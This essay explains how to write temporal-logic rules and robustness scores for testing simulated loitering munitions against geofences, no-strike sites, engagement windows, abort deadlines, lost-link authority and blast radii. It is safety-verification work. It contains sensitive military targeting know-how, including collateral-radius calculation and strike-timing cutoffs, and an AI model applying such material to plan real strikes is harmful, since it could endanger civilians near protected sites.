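The truck that drives east covers 200 m during the dive and takes the munition out of the area with it. The decision to attack was sound when the munition made it, at least if nobody expected the truck to keep moving. The parked truck is a similar case, except that the munition moved and the target didn't. (A strike planned 40 m from a clinic is a bad idea anyway. Enlarging the site by the effects radius would rule it out.)

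In the ambulance case, the munition attacked a clinic but drifted and missed. Without the drift, the same decision would have put the warhead inside the wall. A tester who used only the detonation rule would record the flight as a pass.

The American directive refers to *completing* engagements within the area, which favours using the detonation rule to decide whether a mission passed. The release rule is better for diagnosis. If a flight passes at release but fails at detonation, the engineer checks the guidance or the target's movement, whereas a failure at release leads the engineer to check the decision software, wherever the warhead lands. Applying both rules takes almost no extra work because they use the same trace.

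### Flights with no release

Under the usual scoring, the value of the out-of-bounds rule at release equals the margin at the instant of release and +∞ at every other instant. The flight with the eastbound truck therefore scores +100 m.

If the munition never attacks, the flight scores +∞, as it did under the earlier diving rule. The rule holds only because its "if" part never came true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The same flight also satisfies "release implies *outside* the area", so the pass is little evidence of where the munition would release.

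*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a simple check for vacuous passes. The tester writes a second formula stating that the "if" part never happens, here "always not release", and any trace that satisfies it passes the original rule vacuously. If a search simulates 1,000 flights and reports that all of them pass, but the munition attacks in only 60, then only those 60 test the strike rule.

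Vacuous flights also stall the search. Falsification tools usually search for failures by optimising the robustness score, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out. When 940 flights all score +∞, the scores cannot guide the optimiser towards one wind or target position over another.

Storing the flag as a number doesn't help. Suppose a tool stores "release" as 0 or 1 and compares it with 0.5. A release aimed 100 m outside the area then scores −0.5, the larger of −0.5 and −100. A release aimed 1 m outside also scores −0.5. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes a similar problem in a car model, where one output is the gear. Because the gear can only be 1, 2, 3 or 4, robustness stays constant over large regions of the input space.

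### What interface-aware STL adds

Ordinary STL does not distinguish what happens to a system from what the system does in response. *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic* (Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, 2019) lets the tester label each variable as an input or an output. Its opening example is a system that must answer each request with a grant within 2 time units, where a signal counts as a request or a grant once it reaches 4. The request reaches 5, but the grant signal only reaches 1. Ordinary robustness is the larger of −1 and −3, which is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to weaken the request until it no longer counts. An engineer wants the −3, which measures how far the system's response fell short.

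The output robustness score measures how far the outputs are from changing the verdict when the inputs are held fixed. The input vacuity score measures how far the inputs could change without changing the verdict, whatever the outputs were.

| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | positive | vacuously true |
| positive | 0 | true, and the inputs tested the rule |
| negative | 0 | false, and the inputs tested the rule |
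| −∞ | negative | vacuously false |

The choice between ordinary and output robustness can decide whether a search finds a violation. In a model of a car engine, Ferrère and colleagues looked for pedal movements that would upset the mix of air and fuel. When they measured the pedal angle in degrees, searches using either kind of robustness found the same violation. They then changed the unit to revolutions, which keeps the rule's meaning but shrinks the pedal threshold from 10 to 0.028. Ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 simulations, while the search using output robustness found a violation after 88. In an industrial fuel-cell model, a yes-or-no flag limited ordinary robustness to 0.5 or −0.5. Output robustness was more informative, although neither search found a violation.

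Release is an input to a bomb when a pilot presses the button, but it is an output of a loitering munition, which makes the decision itself. The tester chooses to hold release fixed in order to measure the aim point alone. This solves the −0.5 problem, since a release aimed 100 m outside now scores −100 m, but a flight with no release still scores +∞.

Input vacuity can guide the search if release depends on a number. Suppose the munition commits when its recognition score for a target reaches 0.9, and the score peaks at 0.84 during a flight. If the tester labels the score as the input, input vacuity is 0.06, and the search can try to reduce it. Ferrère and colleagues also describe two earlier remedies. One estimates statistically which inputs are likely to make the "if" part of the rule true. The other searches first for the start of a flight that makes the "if" part true, then for a continuation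 that breaks the rule.

### Where a weapon released now would land

Weapons testers usually replace the rare event with a quantity they can measure throughout the flight. At every instant, the simulator computes where the weapon would land if the aircraft released it at that moment, and the program measures that point's signed distance from the boundary.

Pilots have long had the same calculation in the cockpit. Navy Flight Manuals' *Continuously Computed Impact Point (CCIP)* describes a display that marks where a bomb, rocket or gun round would strike if the pilot fired immediately, allowing for dive angle, airspeed, altitude and wind. Rocket safety officers use the related instantaneous impact point, where a rocket would come down if its thrust stopped. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US aviation regulator, lists fixed lines that this point must not cross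 among the most common limits on a launch. Limits on the rocket's present altitude are also common, but similar lines for its present position on the map are uncommon.

Here is part of a flight in which the munition never attacks:

| Time | Predicted impact, east | Margin | "Release implies inside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 s | 9,780 m | +220 m | +∞ |
| 1,310 s | 9,965 m | +35 m | +∞ |
| 1,320 s | 9,850 m | +150 m | +∞ |

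The lowest predicted margin is +35 m, so the search can change the wind or the target's route and see whether the number falls.

A negative predicted margin means that a release at that instant would have landed outside the geofence, but it isn't itself a violation. If the munition holds its fire there, its geofence may be working. Requiring the predicted impact point to stay inside at all times would be much stricter than the commander's rule, because it would forbid the munition even to pass through positions from which an attack would be wrong. Testers should therefore use the predicted margin to guide the search and judge violations by the actual releases and impacts.

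A violation requires a bad position and a release at the same instant. One way to search for both is to reduce the larger of two numbers, the shortfall in the recognition score and the predicted margin, each divided by a typical size. Suppose the predicted margin is −80 m and the recognition score is 0.84, which is 0.06 too low for release. With typical sizes of 100 m and 0.1, the two numbers are −0.8 and +0.6. The recognition shortfall is larger, so the search should now make the target easier to recognise.

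A falling bomb has one predicted impact point, but a loitering munition steers, so its predicted point depends on the target it is tracking. When it is tracking nothing, the tester must choose a stand-in target, such as the nearest vehicle. To predict the point accurately, the tester can copy the simulation at each instant and simulate a dive from there. At one sample a second, a 2,400 s flight needs 2,400 extra dives of 25 s, or 25 times as much simulated time as the flight.

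Simpler predictions take less computation but can be wrong. The FAA guidance warns that one common method, which treats the rocket as if in orbit, gives a point significantly different from the actual impact. It tells operators to use the same method to plan the limits as to enforce them in flight. A weapons tester should also compare the munition's own predictions with the simulated impacts, because a munition with a poor predictor can release when the predicted point is inside the area and then hit outside it.

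### Strikes aborted after release

Some munitions can break off a dive, but only before a certain point. Suppose the invented munition can't pull up in its last 5 s and an abort command takes 2 s to act. The last moment to send that command is then 18 s into the 25 s dive. The FAA makes the same adjustment for rockets. If the last safe point comes 230 s into a flight and the abort system takes 2 s, the limit should be 228 s. The delay includes the time taken by hardware, software, communications and any human decision, and it is much less certain when a person is involved.

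The recall rule is:

always (last moment of recall implies (d_in(predicted impact point) ≥ 0 or the munition has begun to abort))

Suppose the munition dives on a truck that starts 160 m inside the eastern edge and drives east at 8 m/s. After 18 s the truck is still 16 m inside, so a test of its current position passes. But it will travel another 56 m in the 7 s left before impact, which puts the predicted impact 40 m outside, so the munition should have aborted.

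In other cases nothing has failed. If a truck is parked 20 m inside the edge and sets off east 19 s into the dive, it is 28 m outside at impact. The flight still passes at release and at the last moment of recall, and no one could have stopped it after that. The remedy is a wider margin. If trucks in the area can do 8 m/s, aim points should be at least 56 m inside the edge at the last moment of recall.

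The release rule and the detonation rule give different results when a strike is aborted. If the munition commits to a truck 60 m outside the area and breaks off 4 s later, the score is −60 m under the release rule and +∞ under the detonation rule, because nothing detonated. The directive's fallback clause accepts ending the engagement as a response, so the mission arguably complied even though the first decision was wrong. Testers should record these flights separately because they show how often the weapon depends on its last safeguard.

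An aborted munition still has to come down somewhere, so "detonation" in the formula must include self-destruction. Otherwise, a munition that aborts and then blows itself up over the clinic would pass the test. The formula also needs a separate impact event to cover a dud that crashes through the clinic's roof without detonating.

### Several weapons in one trace

Suppose a drone drops one bomb at 600 s and another at 610 s, and each takes 25 s to fall. If the trace has only one column for the aim point, the second bomb's aim point overwrites the first's, and the program compares the impact at 625 s with the wrong target. The trace therefore needs a separate release, aim point and impact for each weapon. The tester then applies the rule to each weapon and keeps the scores separate, because the minimum score would reflect only the worst strike and hide a second bad one.

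Comparing an impact with the aim point chosen at release is difficult in plain STL, which cannot store a value at one event and use it at a later one. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL*)* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) uses an extended language that can. For rules with two nested stored values and a trace of 10,000 samples, the paper's program took about 3 minutes to reach a pass or fail and about 17 minutes to compute robustness. Computing robustness for 1,000 such flights one after another would take about 12 days. It is easier to have the simulator write each weapon's original aim point into every later line of the trace, so that an ordinary STL formula can compare it with the impact point.

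### When a site's protection changes

The no-strike rule has so far assumed that the clinic stays protected throughout. The procedure for changing that comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces. Before anyone can approve and carry out a strike on a site that has lost its protection, the regional command must take the site off the no-strike list and put it on a target list. Only the commander or a designated representative may make the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise, and the command must record the date, time and reason. That record is what a simulation needs, because it turns protection into a yes-or-no signal with a time stamp:

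always (release implies (d_k(aim point) ≥ 0 or site k is unprotected))

The detonation version replaces the release with the detonation and the aim point with the impact point. Suppose the munition commits to the centre of the clinic at 1,200 s and hits it at 1,225 s:

| Change of status | Score at release | Score at detonation |
|---|---|---|
| Loses protection at 1,100 s | +∞ | +∞ |
| Loses protection at 1,215 s | −50 m | +∞ |
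| Regains protection at 1,210 s | +∞ | −50 m |

If the clinic loses protection at 1,215 s, the munition has already begun its dive on a protected site. The instruction requires the clinic's removal from the no-strike list to come before the attack, so the attack is a violation, but the detonation rule misses it. If the clinic regains protection at 1,210 s, the munition still has 8 s in which it could abort, and only the detonation rule catches its failure to do so.

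A single rule can cover both cases with the "since" operator, which looks backwards in time. Under this rule, if the munition hits the clinic, the clinic must have been unprotected at release and at every moment since. If protection returned at 1,222 s, the munition would fail even though it could no longer be recalled. A tester who wants to judge the weapon alone should end the check at the last moment when recall is possible.

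When a site loses protection, staff add a second database record with a hostile category code and leave the original no-strike code in place. A program that searches only for no-strike codes would still treat the site as protected, and one that searches only for hostile codes would treat it as a target even if the command had not finished the change. If the site shows no sign of returning to its original use after 12 months, commands should work to have the no-strike record removed.

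Joint Chiefs of Staff rules also allow a strike before the lists are changed if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site for a military purpose and the strike can't wait, or if troops are under fire from the site. A formula that checks only the list would classify these strikes as violations, so the trace needs another signal for an approved exception. That signal should come from outside the weapon, so that the munition's own software can't mark its strikes as approved.

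The instruction quotes an extra safeguard for hospitals from the Geneva Convention, under which protection ends only after the enemy has ignored a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A tester can write this with "once", another backward-looking operator, by requiring that someone gave a warning before release and that the time limit has since passed. But the invented mission's trace begins at 0 s, so it would not include a warning the commander gave the clinic an hour earlier, and the rule would fail a lawful strike. The record of warnings and status changes therefore has to start before the flight.

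## Time windows and authority to loiter

A munition's authority to strike can begin, end or change in mid-flight, just as a clinic's protection can. In the invented mission it runs from 0600 to 0640, or 0 to 2,400 s, which gives three rules:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| No release outside the window | always (release implies (t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 2,400)) |
| No detonation after closing | always (detonation implies t ≤ 2,400) |
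| Safe state after closing | always (authority lapses implies eventually within 30 s always safe) |

Here t is the time on the simulator's clock. The program treats it like any other measured quantity, so the scores for the first two rules are in seconds. The 30 s figure is invented. The trace has to start before 0 s, or an early release won't appear in it, and continue well past 2,400 s.

### Which event the window governs

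The dive takes 25 s, so the first two rules can disagree:

| Release | Detonation | Margin at release | Margin at detonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,370 s | 2,395 s | +30 s | +5 s |
| 2,380 s | 2,405 s | +20 s | −5 s |
| 2,390 s | 2,415 s | +10 s | −15 s |
| 2,405 s | 2,430 s | −5 s | −30 s |

The last release that satisfies both rules is at 2,375 s. If height and wind can lengthen the dive to 31 s, the last release must be earlier, at 2,369 s, because the longest possible dive sets the limit.

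"Authority to strike ends at 0640" fits either column, so the order must specify which event has to happen by then. The reason for the deadline usually makes this clear. If friendly troops enter the area at 0640, the detonation must happen before they do. If the intelligence about the vehicles will be stale by 0640, the deadline applies to the decision to attack, and a release at 2,390 s is acceptable. If an aircraft that relays the radio link leaves at 0640, the commander probably wants the last moment of recall to come by then. That moment is 18 s into the dive, so the last acceptable release is at 2,382 s. If an order doesn't specify the event, the American directive's word "completing" favours applying the deadline to the detonation.

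A munition that checks the clock only when its window closes, at 2,400 s, can't prevent every late strike. It can still break off a dive that began at 2,390 s, which can be recalled until 2,408 s, but not one that began at 2,380 s, which can be recalled only until 2,398 s. Any dive that begins between 2,375 and 2,382 s will land after the window closes, and the check will come too late to stop it. A tester who tries a release every 10 s would hit that 7 s interval at most once.

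A rule that restricts only when a munition detonates would let it begin an attack before it is authorized. For example, a munition that commits 10 s before the window opens and lands 15 s after it opens would satisfy the rule.

### Stopping, or asking an operator

The third rule depends on the definition of "safe". One workable definition is that the munition has disarmed its warhead and is either on the ground or on an approved route to a landing point. If the tester counts an exploded munition as safe, a strike at 2,415 s satisfies the rule with 15 s to spare, so this rule can't replace the second. The inner "always" prevents a munition from satisfying the rule by disarming for one second and then re-arming.

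Written out in full, the "until" version of the directive's fallback clause is:

always (unable to finish in time implies ((no attack until operator input) or always no attack))

"No attack" means that the munition neither begins nor continues a dive. The rule must also allow for the second condition never coming true, because the standard "until" requires it to come true eventually. Without this allowance, a munition that lost its radio link and never attacked again would fail the test.

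The Department of Defense directive sets no deadline and leaves open several other facts that the formula needs. It doesn't specify who determines that the weapon is unable to finish. A munition whose software expects a 20 s dive would detect no problem at 2,378 s, so the tester should take that signal from the simulator. The directive also doesn't specify whether a bare acknowledgement counts as operator input, or what terminating means once a dive can no longer be called off. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon comes closest to a deadline, since operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but that limit is defined by damage rather than in seconds.

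The directive's glossary lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, so the test should include a lost link. A munition that requests input, receives no reply and circles for another hour satisfies the formula above but breaks the safe-state rule after 30 s, so both are worth testing.

### How far an event can shift

Time robustness measures how far a trace could move in time, as the scores for place rules do for space. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the largest shift, earlier or later, that leaves the verdict unchanged. Its sign means the same as the sign of a distance score.

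For a single release and a fixed window, this is just the number of seconds to the nearer end, which the clock-based rules already give. It adds something when place and time interact. Suppose the commander closes the airspace over the airfield from 1,800 s onwards, and three munitions obey:

| Flight | Distance margin | Delay it could absorb |
|---|---|---|
| A flies out at 30 m/s, crossing the edge at 1,790 s | +300 m | 10 s |
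| B circles outside, never closer than 300 m | +300 m | any |
| C circles outside, never closer than 20 m | +20 m | any |

A gust is most likely to push flight C into the zone. A late launch would be a problem only for flight A, even though A and B have the same distance margin. Testers should use the distance margin in metres to assess the risk from wind and navigation errors, and the time margin in seconds to assess the risk from slow software or delayed messages.

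The margin also depends on which events shift. Flight A can tolerate the munition running 10 s late if the closure takes effect on time, but only 5 s late if the closure also comes 5 s early. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) distinguishes synchronous shifts, in which all signals move together, from asynchronous shifts, in which each moves by its own amount. In its example, the same pair of signals has a synchronous robustness of 12 and an asynchronous robustness of 3. The asynchronous figure is safer to use for a mission in which several computers keep their own time.

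Shifting a trace later also leaves a gap at its beginning. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies* fills such gaps by repeating the first value, but this would represent a fixed-wing munition as hovering, which it cannot do. Recording some of the flight before the period under test provides real data to fill the gap.

Some testers write the window as an interval, "always before opening, no release", with release as a yes-or-no flag. A munition that commits 2 s after opening then gets the same score as one that commits 20 minutes after, so the search can't favor the one that came closer to a violation. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, had this problem with a car model that was not supposed to reach fourth gear in the first 4 s. They added a second part to the rule that averages the score over the following seconds. An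 input that makes the car reach fourth gear just after 4 s then scores worse than one that makes it shift much later. With this change, the search found a violation in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with none under the original rule.

### Metres and seconds in one score

Taking the smaller of a score in metres and a score in seconds can also stall a search. In this example, the rule requires the impact to be inside the area and the release to be inside the window. A westerly wind pushes the impact point steadily towards the eastern edge, while the munition commits at 2,390 s in every flight. If the score in seconds is the smaller, the combined score does not change as the impact point nears the edge.

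| Flight | Distance inside edge | Time before closing | Minimum | Minimum after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 m | 10 s | 10 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 100 m | 10 s | 10 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 15 m | 10 s | 10 | 0.005 |
| 4 | −5 m | 10 s | −5 | −0.002 |

The score's sign is always right, so the verdicts are too. But the unscaled score stays at 10 while the munition drifts 385 m towards a violation, so it doesn't guide a search program towards stronger winds. Writing the time in minutes would change the scores completely, even though the flights would be the same. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that such a number has no direct physical interpretation, and they attribute this to the standard scoring of STL.

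They suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. The last column divides by the largest possible margins, which are 3,000 m in the middle of the rectangle and 1,200 s in the middle of the window. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) has a variant that maps scores to between 0 and 1 and sets every negative score to 0. This is enough for a search that stops at the first violation, but it can't show which of two violations is worse.

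Scaling helps with flight 3 but not with flight 2, where the 10 s margin still masks the 100 m margin. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) warns that masking can persist even after appropriate scaling, and gives the search every rule's score instead of only the minimum. Part of the trouble here is the choice of scale. Dividing each margin by the size of a plausible error, say 50 m of drift and 2 s of delay, gives 2 for distance and 5 for time in flight 2, so distance becomes the minimum. Those error sizes are guesses too, but a tester can check them against flight data.

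ForeSee, a falsification tool, avoids the comparison. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how it computes a numerical score for one chosen part of the rule and a pass or fail for the rest. If ForeSee scores the distance, the four flights score 400, 100, 15 and −5, and the search can follow the falling score. If it scores the time, the first three flights all score 10, which gives the search no direction. Because the better part isn't known in advance, ForeSee treats the choice as a tree of options, runs a short search on each branch, and gives more simulations to the branches where the score falls fastest. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019), which calls rescaling the naive solution, describes a method that also uses results to learn which part of a rule to pursue.

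Concentrating on one part works less well when a violation requires several parts to fail at once, as with rules for zones that are open only at set times.

Other measures help more with ranking violations than with finding them. For each simple comparison, *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) divides the time by the length of the plan, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the distance. Ordinary robustness scores an incursion that stays 30 m deep at −30, whether it lasts 10 s or 100 s. If the weight makes 10 s count as 1 m, the combined measure scores the shorter incursion at about −31 and the longer one at about −40.

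Halder and colleagues also rank the rules by priority, so that no amount of lateness can outweigh a hit on the clinic. Under strict ranking, however, an impact 3.006 m inside the clinic's wall would absurdly count as worse than one 3.005 m inside that also came 15 minutes after the engagement window closed. They therefore sort violations into bands and move to the next rule when two violations fall in the same band.

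### Zones with their own hours

Commanders often switch kill boxes and no-fire areas on and off within a single mission, so the formulas must include whether each one is active:

| Zone | Formula |
|---|---|
| Kill box | always (release implies (aim point inside and box active)) |
| Temporary no-fire area | always (detonation implies (impact point outside or area inactive)) |

The second formula covers only the point of impact, and the effects need a wider boundary.

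Suppose a no-fire area covers a road from 1,200 to 1,500 s while an aid convoy passes. A munition that commits to a truck on the road at 1,180 s and dives for 25 s hits it at 1,205 s, 5 s after the area becomes active. The last safe time to commit is therefore 1,175 s, and every switch from permitted to forbidden has its own such cutoff. A dive that begins at 1,480 s lands at 1,505 s, just after the restriction ends. This strike complies with the rule, but it would have broken it if the dive had been 6 s shorter than expected.

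To break the no-fire rule, the munition must land on the road at 1,200 s or later. If ForeSee scores the distance, every impact before 1,200 s passes with a score of plus infinity. If it scores the time, every impact off the road does too. Either way, the search must meet one condition before it gets any guidance on the other. Scaling both margins and reducing the larger one, as for rare releases, is probably more useful.

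Zone hours also change after launch. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), the operations staff announce when a change takes effect, then should confirm with all liaison elements that it has been passed on. A munition has no liaison officer to confirm this, so the trace needs two versions of every zone, the one the commander ordered and the one the munition has stored. The formula should use the commander's version, and the stored version helps explain a failure.

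### Renewal, withdrawal and lost messages

Suppose the commander withdraws authority at 1,500 s, but jamming has cut the link and the munition dives on a truck at 1,600 s. The attack complied with the munition's stored orders but violated the orders in force, because its authority had ended 100 s earlier. If the message never arrives, the munition could keep attacking until 2,400 s.

One protection is to make authority expire unless someone keeps renewing it:

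always (release implies once within the last 300 s a renewal arrived)

If the last renewal arrived at 1,450 s, the munition must stop committing to attacks at 1,750 s. In the worst case, a renewal arrives just before the withdrawal, so the munition can keep committing to attacks for another 300 s, and a final dive can add 25 s. A shorter period reduces that exposure, but it also lets an enemy disarm the munition with a shorter burst of jamming. The directive allows this kind of trade-off, because its definition of minimising failure excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

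Expiry only partly makes up for a prohibition that a munition never received. If a munition has just received a renewal but the convoy's no-fire area never reaches it, it could attack the road for up to five minutes while still following the instructions it has. Sending the current list of zones with every renewal would help, because a munition could not then receive a renewal without the list.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the headquarters sends a renewal at 1,490 s and a withdrawal at 1,500 s, but the withdrawal arrives at 1,505 s and the renewal at 1,510 s. A munition that obeys the latest arrival regains authority that the commander has withdrawn. It should compare when the messages were sent and ignore the older one. A search will find this fault only if it can delay each message separately, because a single delay applied to the whole link keeps the messages in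 order.

The order should specify whether a munition that receives a late extension may re-arm or needs a new authorisation. If the commander extends the window to 3,000 s but the message arrives at 2,410 s, the munition has already begun to make itself safe.

### Clocks and time zones

A munition checks the window against its own clock, which may be wrong. An ordinary quartz clock might drift by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 s a day. Over the 40-minute window the drift is a harmless 0.05 s or so, but a munition that nobody has synchronised for a month could be 52 s out. Small timing errors matter more at high speed. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running continuously for about 100 hours, and rounding in its software had thrown its timing off by a third of a second, so it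 searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

Differences between time scales can cause larger errors than clock drift. GPS time does not include leap seconds and has been 18 s ahead of civil time (UTC) since 2017. If staff write the window in GPS time and the munition reads it as UTC, the munition will open and close the window 18 s late. Even if it calculated its last safe release time correctly, it would commit 18 s after that time, at 2,393 s, and land at 2,418 s.

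Time-zone mistakes are cruder. During the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, bombers from Nicaragua missed their American fighter escort by an hour, probably because someone had confused Nicaraguan and Cuban time. An hour's error would shift the invented window entirely outside the real one. A half-hour error, possible where local time is offset by a half hour, would leave 10 minutes of overlap, and a few strikes in those minutes could make the settings look right.

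A simulation misses all these errors if the munition and the formula use the same clock and the same mission file. The formula should use the simulator's true time and a window that someone has entered directly from the written order, independently of the mission file. The search can then vary the munition's clock error like any other disturbance.

The recording interval also adds error. FalCAuN, another falsification tool, checks signals only at separate instants, and Khandait and colleagues report that this is why an independent check failed to confirm some of its results. A trace sampled once a second can record a detonation up to a second late, so the simulator should store the exact time of each release and impact.

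### When time or fuel runs out

A loitering munition that finds no target still has to come down. The Israeli Harpy, which homes on enemy radars, destroys itself if it finds none, while the later Harop can fly back and land. A munition can also ditch, gliding or diving into the ground with its warhead disarmed. Any of these can meet the time limit but break a rule about location, such as a geofence.

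Suppose the invented munition is at (9,000, 5,000) when its authority ends, and its recovery point is at (0, 500). The straight line home passes over the centre of the helicopter pad, whose airspace the commander has closed. That route is about 10,060 m long and takes 335 s at 30 m/s in still air, or twice that against a 15 m/s headwind. The munition could not meet a rule that required it to land within 30 s of the window closing, so "safe" has to include a disarmed munition on its way home. If the order limits the whole operation to 40 minutes, which is one possible reading of the UN draft's limits on duration, the munition has to turn for home by 2,065 s to allow for the 335 s flight.

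Ditching needs less fuel but gives less control over where the munition comes down. From a height of 300 m, a munition that glides 8 m for every metre it sinks can travel 2,400 m, which is far enough to reach the neighbouring country from anywhere east of 8,000 m. It could also crash into the clinic, and only the separate impact event would record that crash.

Self-destruction leaves no live warhead behind, but it counts as a detonation. If a munition's authority ends at 2,400 s and it destroys itself in response at 2,401 s, it breaks the rule against detonating after the window closes. The tester must either write an exception or require the munition to self-destruct earlier. Location also matters, because if the munition destroys itself 100 m above the clinic, the building is within its effects radius.

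All three choices need somewhere acceptable to end the flight and enough fuel to get there. At every instant the simulator can calculate the flying time left and subtract the time needed to reach the nearest approved landing or disposal point by a permitted route. Calling the result the reserve, the rule is:

always (reserve ≥ 0)

The reserve can be calculated at every moment of the flight, so a search can reduce it by strengthening the headwind or by placing a target that the munition is likely to pursue far from home. If the reserve goes negative at 1,900 s, the munition no longer has an acceptable way to end the flight, although it may stay in the air for several more minutes without breaking any other rule.

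## Fragments, blast and delivery error

A warhead that lands 1 m outside the clinic's wall passes the no-strike rule at detonation with a score of +1 m, even though its fragments fly through the windows. The rule tests only the point of impact, but a detonation can injure people far from that point. To protect them, a rule must require a minimum distance between the impact and the site.

### Enlarging sites and shrinking areas

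Call the distance R, which in the invented mission is the effects radius of 150 m. For each protected site k, the rule is:

always (detonation implies d_k(impact point) ≥ R)

The score is the signed distance minus R. A tester can check that a circle of radius R around the impact point does not reach the clinic, or enlarge the clinic by R in every direction and check that the impact point lies outside the larger shape. The two tests always agree because the distance between the impact point and the clinic is the same measured from either one. Enlarging the clinic is usually more convenient, since the program does it once, before the first flight, and then tests points as before.

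A keep-in area shrinks instead, because the whole circle fits inside only if its centre is at least R from every edge. The authorised rectangle therefore loses a 150 m strip on every side and now runs from 150 to 9,850 m east and from 150 to 5,850 m north.

Two strikes show the difference this makes:

| Impact point | Limit | Distance from the limit | Score with R = 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7,180, 3,000) | Clinic | 130 m outside | −20 m |
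| (9,950, 1,000) | Authorised area | 50 m inside | −100 m |
| (9,950, 1,000) | Border | 450 m short | +300 m |

Both strikes pass every rule that tests only the impact point. When the radius is included, the first strike is 20 m too close to the clinic. The effects of the second reach 100 m outside the authorised area but stop 300 m short of the border.

When the clinic is enlarged, its sides move out by 150 m and its corners become quarter-circles, because every point on the new edge must be exactly 150 m from the clinic. A planner who instead draws a square with 400 m sides forbids too much. An impact at (7,180, 3,180) is 130 m east and 130 m north of the clinic's north-east corner, or 184 m away. It clears the 150 m limit by 34 m but lies 20 m inside the square. Scoring a rectangle with four comparisons, one for each side, makes the same mistake. The error is on the safe side, but a search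 program would report such strikes as violations and someone would have to remove them.

Enlarging no-strike zones also quickly reduces the area where strikes are allowed. The clinic covers 1 hectare, and its enlarged zone covers 14. Where listed buildings stand less than 300 m apart, their enlarged zones overlap, and in a town centre they may leave nowhere to strike. Applying the 150 m margin inside a keep-in area can eliminate it. For example, a corridor 250 m wide along a road contains no point that is 150 m from both edges, so every strike in it fails. That result may be right because the warhead is too big for the corridor, or it may be wrong because the commander meant to limit only where warheads land.

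### How US forces build the radius

American planners call such a distance the collateral effects radius. According to the released 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they calculate it from the reach of the warhead's dominant effect and the weapon's total error.

Fragments are usually the main danger to people in the open. The method defines their reach as the distance beyond which a person has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound, assuming the person is standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. For people indoors, the main danger is building collapse, so the method uses a different threshold, less than 1 percent structural damage from blast. The reach of blast grows roughly as the cube root of the weight of explosive, so doubling the reach takes about eight times as much explosive.

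Total error combines two distances. Delivery error is the radius of a circle around the aim point in which 90 percent of the weapons should land. Target location error is the distance within which the target's true position lies 90 percent of the time. Planners take the root of the sum of the squares, so errors of 8 m and 6 m give:

√(8² + 6²) = 10 m

Adding the two errors would give 14 m, which is too pessimistic because independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction. The formula is exact when both errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction.

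If the invented munition has these errors, its collateral effects radius is 150 + 10 = 160 m. The instruction states only that the published values "combine" the two parts, which most naturally means adding them. The Joint Chiefs' tables then round the values up. They also give separate values for air bursts, which matter for a munition that destroys itself at altitude. If it bursts 100 m above flat ground, a sphere around it with a radius of 150 m meets the ground in a circle with a radius of only 112 m, though an air burst may spread fragments differently.

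A tester needs both the 150 m and 160 m distances, for different events. At release, nobody knows exactly where the weapon will land, so the rule should keep the aim point 160 m from the clinic. At detonation, the simulator has already applied the errors and recorded the actual impact, so the rule should use 150 m. Using 160 m at detonation would count the errors twice.

For a moving target, planners must compare the radius with the target's distance from the nearest protected object at the moment of detonation. Suppose the target of the first strike in the table was a truck that was at (7,380, 3,000) when the munition committed and was driving west at 8 m/s. At release the truck was 330 m from the clinic, a margin of +170 m. By detonation, 25 s later, it had travelled 200 m and no margin remained. The method assumes that the weapon updates its aim as the target manoeuvres, and that it hits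 a moving target about as accurately as a parked one. A simulation can check the second assumption.

The instruction also permits planners to draw the radius around protected objects near a target's likely route instead of around the target. The enlarged clinic zone is drawn this way. The truck must be outside this 160 m zone when the warhead detonates. A munition that cannot break off its dive should therefore commit only while the truck is at least 360 m from the clinic, because the truck might drive 200 m towards it during the dive. If the munition can break off until 7 s before impact, the truck needs to be only 216 m away then.

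Testers outside the military can't look up the real radii, because the tables are on a password-protected classified network. The group that produces the tables updates them every year. The method has also changed, and the trade publication Defense Daily describes a later edition of the instruction, 3160.01C, as classified. A tester without access has to assume a radius, and should repeat the search with a larger one to see how many verdicts change.

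### What the threshold permits

The 10 percent threshold applies to each person separately, so it allows a higher risk that someone in a group is hurt. If 20 people are queuing outside the clinic, all exactly 150 m from the detonation, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious wound, the chance that at least one person is seriously wounded is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. That strike scores 0 m, on the line between passing and failing. The test therefore needs a larger radius for a crowd than for a lone sentry, or a rule about the number of people hurt.

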